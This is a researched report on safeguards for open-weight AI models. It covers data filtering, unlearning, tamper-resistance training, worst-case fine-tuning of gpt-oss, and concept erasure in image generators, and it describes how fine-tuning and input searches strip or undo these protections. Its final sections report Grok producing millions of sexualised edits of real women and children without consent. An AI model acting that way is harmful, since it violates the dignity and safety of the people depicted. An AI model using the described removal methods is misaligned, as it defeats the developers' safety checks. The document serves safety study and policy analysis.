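OpenAI can retrain its hosted models whenever GPT-Red finds a new weakness, but nobody can update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

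Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without filters and fine-tune its refusals away. People have published thousands of variants of open models that were fine-tuned to disable the safeguards.

The developer can still keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains little. The developer can also try to make the model hard to retrain. Neither approach is guaranteed to work. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase how much of both an attacker needs.

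### Filtering biology out of the training data

Filtering removes selected text from the pre-training data before a model can learn from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data with certain biology text removed. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, such as facts about virology and laboratory techniques, that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. This let them publish their models and most of their methods.

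The filter has a cheap stage and a more careful one, like Anthropic's cascade of classifiers:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on the proxy topics and lists their key terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for these terms. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 91% of the total.
3. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those that it judges to be about the proxy topics.

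Running the classifier took about 0.8% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The first phase used 500 billion tokens of general text, and the second used 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the term search had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The "weak" filter was identical in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed only 5.0%. Both filters deleted many harmless documents, because the researchers preferred that to missing relevant ones.

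O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with four answers per question. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they made two stricter versions. One has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other models could answer without seeing the question. In the other, which has 1,076 questions, the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

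The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer separately. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal states that accompany harmful text. Before any tampering, filtering was therefore about as effective as the best existing method.

The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of common sense, reading comprehension, and all 57 MMLU subjects except four related to biology. They caution that deleting so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

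### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

Filtering had a much clearer advantage once the researchers retrained the models. They fine-tuned each one on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the filter's key terms, for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. For comparison, they also fine-tuned unfiltered models with circuit breakers in the same way, some of which had also been trained to withstand deliberate disturbances of their internal states.

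The filtered models resisted attacks best, outperforming earlier methods by more than a factor of ten, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Those methods had typically failed within several hundred steps. The main exception to the filtered models' lead was an attack that directly altered their internal states. It raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but not when they rated each answer separately, so the researchers suspect that it mostly made the models better at guessing.

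Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly restored the biology knowledge in the models with circuit breakers but did not change the filtered models' scores. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could accidentally remove a safeguard like circuit breakers.

A likely explanation is that methods applied after pre-training hide knowledge without erasing it, as *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found with copyrighted books. A model trained on filtered data has much less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover, so the attacker has to teach it the subject.

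An attack of 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two high-end processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor, that costs about $100. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data are the real obstacle, because creating the WMDP collections and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain. But a year later, in a paper led by the same two researchers, Casper and colleagues wrote that it is unclear whether getting the data is a meaningful barrier.

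The experiment also used only small models that had no training as chat assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers designed the attacks on their own defence, so someone else might find stronger attacks. A multiple-choice test of proxy facts does not measure whether a model could help anyone make a weapon.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered each question both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

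The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering reduces what a model can recall, but not its ability to read a scientific text and apply it. This limits the protection, because many assistants can search the web and add what they find to the prompt.

Circuit breakers worked better here, since they react to the subject of the text wherever the information comes from. Models with circuit breakers often failed to give the right answer even when the text they were given contained it. Filtered models with circuit breakers had both kinds of protection and resisted some other attacks better. But no combination stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

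How much this gap matters depends on how easy the dangerous information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can retrieve it, a person could use the same tool without the model. But an untrained person may not know what to search for or how to put the results together. Human experts are better than laypeople at finding answers on the web in their own field, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

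A company that hosts its model could train it without dual-use material, keep that material in a separate database, and let the model consult it only for verified researchers. This would be another way to provide the kind of verified access that Anthropic offers to life scientists.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training before releasing the weights. The model has around 3 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot announced it in October 2026, amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026).

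According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced this to security-related text in the data used between pre-training and fine-tuning, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It then removed both and kept the general programming material.

To measure the effect, Moonshot used its own test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

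| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, which was already strong. NIST published an evaluation in which K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for such work as of June 2026. Even without the security data, the released K3.1 Pro is therefore far more useful to an attacker than the model it replaced.

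The score also applies only to the model as released. Someone who fine-tunes it on security material could recover some of what the cuts removed, and the 90.5% roughly indicates how much they might recover. The gap is too small for the missing data to hinder them much.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep the open release from pushing the limits of hacking ability, and it says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as those checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier considers this a serious argument but notes that the key comparison relies on an internal test that outsiders cannot check. Even so, few developers have published scores for the same model with and without such a cut.

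### Why filtering did less against hacking

One hypothesis is that skill at hacking largely follows from skill at programming. To exploit a software flaw, a model has to read code, work out what the program does with unusual input, try something and correct its mistakes, all of which it learns from ordinary debugging. Removing every text about attacks would therefore leave most of the skill in place. Biology tests like WMDP-Bio instead ask for specific facts, which a model usually cannot work out if it never read them.

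No experiment has directly tested whether better general training improves a model's hacking ability even without security data, but some evidence suggests it would. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss on hacking exercises and barely improved its scores. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools or giving up on a promising approach too early. If general ability limits a model's success at hacking, improving that ability should help with or without security data. Casper and colleagues still list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, and give offensive and defensive cybersecurity as their example.

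O'Brien and colleagues propose a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, which are tendencies such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests. Filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models less resistant to attack. They suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a propensity needs no precise knowledge and can emerge without such documents. Programming skill resembles a propensity in that no small set of documents contains it, though it is neither a propensity nor a single fact.

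The two experiments also differ in their starting point, which has nothing to do with the subject. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably retained whatever K3's original pre-training had taught it about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of training.

Moonshot's test is also closer to an open-book exam. The model receives the source code and a hint, and the filtered biology models also did well when they had the relevant text. A fairer comparison would be to train two models from scratch, one without security material, and test both on facts about known flaws and on writing exploits. If the hypothesis is right, the filtered model should do much worse on the facts and only slightly worse on the exploits.

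Filtering does not always work in biology either. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data was not halved. The two models differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment. Halving a large collection may still leave most facts mentioned several times, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics, and that its success may depend on details that developers rarely publish.

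### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, when it is too late to filter the training data. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of texts on everything else. Further training then makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, or disrupts its internal states when it processes those texts, while preserving its performance on the retain set. Circuit breakers can also be used for unlearning.

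Unlearning takes far less computation than training a new model, and afterward the model may score no better than chance on questions about the forgotten subject. But according to Casper and colleagues, attackers have consistently undone the effects of the leading methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace true knowledge with false. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. The false documents slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that the texts familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which made the answers easier to guess, and that errors invented separately for each document did not form a coherent false belief.

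### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied adversarial training to this problem. Their method, TAR, has the same structure as training an image classifier with PGD, except that the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of an image. It starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning or refusal training and repeats the following round:

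1. The program makes a copy of the model, and a simulated attacker fine-tunes the copy for several steps to remove the safeguard.
2. The program measures how well the safeguard survived in the copy.
3. It works out how to change the weights so that the attack would have been less successful, and averages this over several different attackers.
4. It adds a correction that preserves the model's performance on harmless text, then updates the original model.

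As a formula, the aim is to find

min over θ of *a* · E[ *L*₁(attack(θ)) ] + *b* · *L*₂(θ).

- θ stands for the weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack.
- E is the average over the attacks used in training.
- *L*₁ is high when the attack has succeeded.
- *L*₂ is high when the model predicts harmless text badly or its internal states on such text have drifted from their earlier values.
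- *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims.

An exact solution would have to trace how each original weight influences every step of the attack, which takes too much computation. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. If the attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, TAR calculates whether the attacker would do worse with a value slightly above or below 0.53, and moves the original 0.50 in that direction.

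The choice of *L*₁ was critical. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible for weapons knowledge, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible, as measured by entropy. With four possible next tokens, for example, the entropy is 1.39 if each has a probability of 25%, but only 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. With this target, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step.

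Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported that the safeguards could withstand hundreds of fine-tuning steps. The team did not try to stop jailbreaks, and assumed that an attacker would not spend a large fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch.

### How long tamper resistance lasts

Outside tests of TAR were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which models trained with TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, produced less fluent text and lost unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of their comparison for these reasons and because it takes a lot of computation and is delicate to run. The tenfold advantage of filtering was therefore measured against circuit breakers and similar methods, not TAR.

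Little had changed by August 2026. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the developers' own tests, so it is not directly comparable with results from outside attacks.

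Part of the difficulty is that each method trains against a narrow class of attacks, usually some form of fine-tuning. An attacker can also merge the model with another or compress it, and researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant models against these changes. Casper and colleagues suggest training against more varied attacks, or starting tamper-resistance training during pre-training. They add that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply enough after pre-training.

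### OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss

If safeguards on an open model will not last, a developer can assess how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but not build a similar one from scratch. They used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models released.

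They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests, which cut the refusal rate to nearly zero and left the model's general abilities intact. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology version trained on expert questions with access to a web browser, and the hacking version trained on 264 exercises from security competitions.

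On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the approximate expert score of 20%. Testing only the released version would have shown a developer how well the model refuses, but not what it could do for someone who removed the refusals.

The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's biology tests, and led by one point on that one. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model.

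Fine-tuning produced no statistically clear gain in hacking. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the exercises in simulated computer networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level competition problems. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but making them on a live system would risk discovery.

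OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how these results informed the release. The company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Its internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

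Wallace and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their test. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try teaching the model the material that the filters had removed. A better attack could appear years after the release, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw the model. They also did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those already were. That error makes the danger added by gpt-oss look larger than it was, which is the safer mistake when deciding whether to release a model.

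Few developers have followed the example. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. They also suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch how people use a model while they can still change their plans. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps for more than a week before publishing the weights, although it had already announced the date when it would publish them.

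Comparing a new model only with existing ones also lets small increases add up. If every release may exceed the best open model by 3 points, ten releases can raise the best open model's score by 30 points without any of them looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute danger as well. On Moonshot's test, its open models went from solving a third of the exploit tasks to four fifths in a single release, and Moonshot could still accurately describe the new model as behind the best closed ones.

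## Image generators and the removal of forbidden content

Developers of open-weight image generators learned early that users can remove safeguards. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into pictures, came with a filter for sexual images that anyone could switch off. Researchers then tried to change the weights so that the model would not produce unwanted content. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep users from removing its safeguards, but it cannot tell whether the person in an uploaded photograph has agreed to the edit.

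### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing random noise in steps. In training, a program adds noise to captioned images, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy image, the caption and the step number. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise the model predicts, for example 50 times. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

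To make the picture follow the prompt, the program gets two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

ε(used) = ε(*x*ₜ, *t*) + α · [ε(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) − ε(*x*ₜ, *t*)].

Here *x*ₜ is the unfinished image at step *t*, *c* is the prompt, ε is the predicted noise and α is the strength of the guidance. Suppose the model predicts noise of 0.2 for one number in the image without the prompt and 0.5 with it. With α = 7, the program uses 0.2 + 7 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.3.

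### Where a safeguard can act

A developer can remove unwanted pictures from the training data, block prompts, change the model's weights or check the finished image. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes the limits of several of these methods. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 hours of processor time. On 4,703 test prompts, the model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Users also complained that the filtering had made the pictures worse.

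A prompt filter takes little computation, but many of those test prompts contain no reference to nudity, so a list of forbidden words would miss them. A filter on the finished image works however the user phrased the request. But it is an image classifier, so adversarial examples can fool it, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete it. The program can also steer each image away from unwanted content during generation, but a user with the code can remove that step too.

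### Erasing a concept from the weights

Gandikota and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model itself, so that a prompt for the forbidden concept pushes the picture away from it. Their method, called ESD, needs only a short description of the concept, such as an artist's name, and no new pictures. It minimises the squared distance between the model's prediction and a target:

‖ε(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) − ( ε₀(*x*ₜ, *t*) − η · [ε₀(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) − ε₀(*x*ₜ, *t*)] )‖².

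- *c* is now the description of the concept to erase.
- ε is the prediction of the model in training, and ε₀ is that of a frozen copy of the original.
- η sets how strongly training pushes away from the concept.

In the example above, the original model predicts 0.2 without the concept and 0.5 with it, so with η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If training has left the prediction without a prompt unchanged, a later request for the concept gives 0.2 + 7 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −1.9 instead of 2.3, so guidance now suppresses the concept rather than strengthening it.

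The effect depends on which weights the developer changes. ESD-x changes only the layers through which the prompt influences the picture, which suits erasing an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits erasing nudity, which can appear even when the user doesn't ask for it. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that even a user with access to the weights could not bypass the erasure.

### Whether erased concepts return

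Later tests contradicted that claim. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then ran two automated searches for inputs that would bring the concepts back. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in images from an ordinary prompt and from the more successful search, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still be able to draw.

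| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, stronger search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts. The searches show that some methods mostly teach the model to avoid a concept, while others seem to destroy more of its knowledge of the concept but also do more damage to everything else. These results still depend on the kind of attack. When Lu and colleagues gave the STEREO model a picture that the original model had partly finished, the erased concept appeared in 21.2% of the completed images. This matters for image editing, where the user also supplies part of the picture.

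Erasure can fail even when no one attacks the model. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six methods with 5,056 prompts that combine an object with sizes, colours and materials. The erased object still appeared in 23% to 35% of the images, compared with about 92% before erasure. The models' accuracy on objects they were supposed to keep fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, and the drop was largest for objects similar to the erased one. In six categories, erasing a general concept such as "vehicle" left specific ones such as "car" in more than 80% of cases. Erasing a couch could also transfer its colour to a plant in the same picture.

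Newer methods better balance erasing concepts with following prompts, at least in their developers' own tests. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) introduces CeFlune, which erased concepts 96.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The score for how well pictures match their prompts fell only from 25.75 to 24.57. Another method, SAeUron, erased concepts 100% of the time but cut that score to 14.07, so a model can have a perfect erasure rate because it no longer draws much correctly.

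Ordinary fine-tuning can partly undo an erasure by accident, as it did with circuit breakers in language models. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the models on four pictures of a dog. When they used ESD for the erasure, the success rate of their basic test for generating a gun rose from 2% to 24%. Of the two adversarial tests, one rose in success rate from 20% to 51% and the other fell from 47% to 24%.

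Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to bring certain parts of the network back towards their original behaviour. Their method, SHACE, leaves the 30 most stable of these parts untouched and stores the erasure elsewhere. The basic success rate then rose only from 0% to 6%, compared with 34% without this protection. They acknowledge that SHACE and similar methods cannot guarantee protection against someone who deliberately teaches the model the concept again.

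A method that resists fine-tuning may still be weak against other attacks. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), golf balls erased with ESD-u returned after fine-tuning on only 50 images, while Van Gogh's style, erased with ESD-x, did not. ESD-u probably failed because it changes the same weights as ordinary fine-tuning. But ESD-x did much worse than ESD-u against the input searches by Lu and colleagues, so a developer has to test against both kinds of attack.

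### Grok's edits of real people

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI let its chatbot Grok edit images on the social network X, which xAI owns. Users could publicly ask Grok to alter a photograph in a post, and Grok's account published the result in the same thread. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted on 2 January that such images of minors apparently broke xAI's rules.

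Previously, someone who wanted such a picture had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and publish it elsewhere. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that Grok combined these steps in a single public post.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The New York Times, which published the article, used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

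The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed about 65% as sexualised, which extrapolates to roughly three million images overall. Its figure is higher partly because it also covers men and children and counts anyone in swimwear or underwear.

The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone. Vergnolle (2026) therefore overstates the certainty in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* by citing "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH also did not look at the original photographs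 or try to determine consent.

### The restrictions and whether they worked

X limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers on 8 January. Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune, quotes Grok's announcement of the change the next day. The limit reduced the number of images but did not stop subscribers from making the same kinds of images. On 14 January, the company said it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the block applied to all X users, including subscribers.

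Conger and colleagues found that, after the new block, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The block did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions and said that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, according to the full results in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The drop could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every equivalent request.

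Those requests were an easy test because the abuse was explicit in the text. Grok therefore had the information it needed to refuse them, and the competitors' refusals show that xAI could have prevented the failure. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

To measure what still got through in public, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million Grok conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March and were able to analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. In 1,526 of them, or 3.05%, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. This share is not directly comparable with the CCDH's 65%, which included every image of a person in swimwear, whoever had asked for it. Still, the number of sexualised images made in public had clearly fallen, although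 the January block had not stopped them completely. The researchers could not see images made in private.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform.

### What regulators did

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations by the time Conger and colleagues published their count on 22 January. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its investigation into X in January. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual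 Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission started an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.

Both investigations moved slowly. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok inquiry in October, and the Commission's inquiry had no outcome when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. She found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

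On 2 December 2026, the EU also began to apply a new ban under its AI Act. The text, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Many of the bikini pictures of adults from January might fall outside this wording. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

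*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reported that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they can offer their systems in the EU. Enforcement has barely begun. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026), published a day later, reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible there.

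### Consent is not in the pixels

The ban depends on consent, which a filter cannot detect in an image. If a woman uploads a photograph of herself and asks to see how she would look in a swimsuit, and a stranger uploads the same photograph with the same request, a filter that judges only content has to treat the two alike, as with dual-use requests to a chat model. A prompt can also misstate consent. In the Reuters test, the prompts included a denial of consent, although the reporters had presumably agreed to the use of their own photographs.

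Concept erasure does not help much here either. Removing nudity from the weights would prevent the most explicit images but not images of people in swimwear, which most people would consider a legitimate subject. Erasing private people from the model would not protect them, because the user supplies the face. Language models trained without biology texts had a similar weakness, because they could still use facts in the prompt.

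Even people find such edits hard to classify. Three of the researchers in the study by Fontana and colleagues labelled the same 200 conversations and sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person, whether the edited image showed the same person, or whether it was intimate. An open-weight model given the whole conversation flagged 2,643 cases, and a human reviewer confirmed 58% of them. If X had used the model as a filter, it would have wrongly blocked up to 2.3% of the other image requests.

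Checking each request separately also misses abuse that builds up across several edits. Fontana and colleagues found that many sexualised images came from several small changes to clothing, pose or setting, each of which can look innocent on its own. They conclude that a safeguard has to consider the original photograph, any reference pictures and the combined effect of all the edits.

A service can avoid judging consent by refusing to sexualise any real person. If the sample from X is typical, this would deny few users a legitimate picture. Only 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases involved users who presented themselves as the person shown, and nobody could verify those claims. A wider ban on changing anyone's clothes would be easier to enforce but would also stop people from virtually trying on a coat or a costume.

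Information about accounts can help stop abuse that cannot be detected from the image. Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases, 170 were responsible for more than one case and accounted for 56% of the total. The nine most active users accounted for 20%. Suspending repeat offenders would therefore have prevented a good part of the abuse, at least until they opened new accounts, but only after they had harmed their first victims.

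### What watermarks add

A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator builds into an image and a matching detector can find later. It can show that an image came from a particular service and, if it includes an identifier, which account made it. According to Jarovsky, EU law has since 2 December also required generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format.

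A watermark does not prevent anyone from making or sharing an image, and a user who runs an open-weight model can remove the step that adds it. Watermarks would have changed little on X in January, where Grok's account published the images under its own name. They are more useful for recognising copies that people post elsewhere, but a platform still has to take those copies down. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image remained available at its direct web address.
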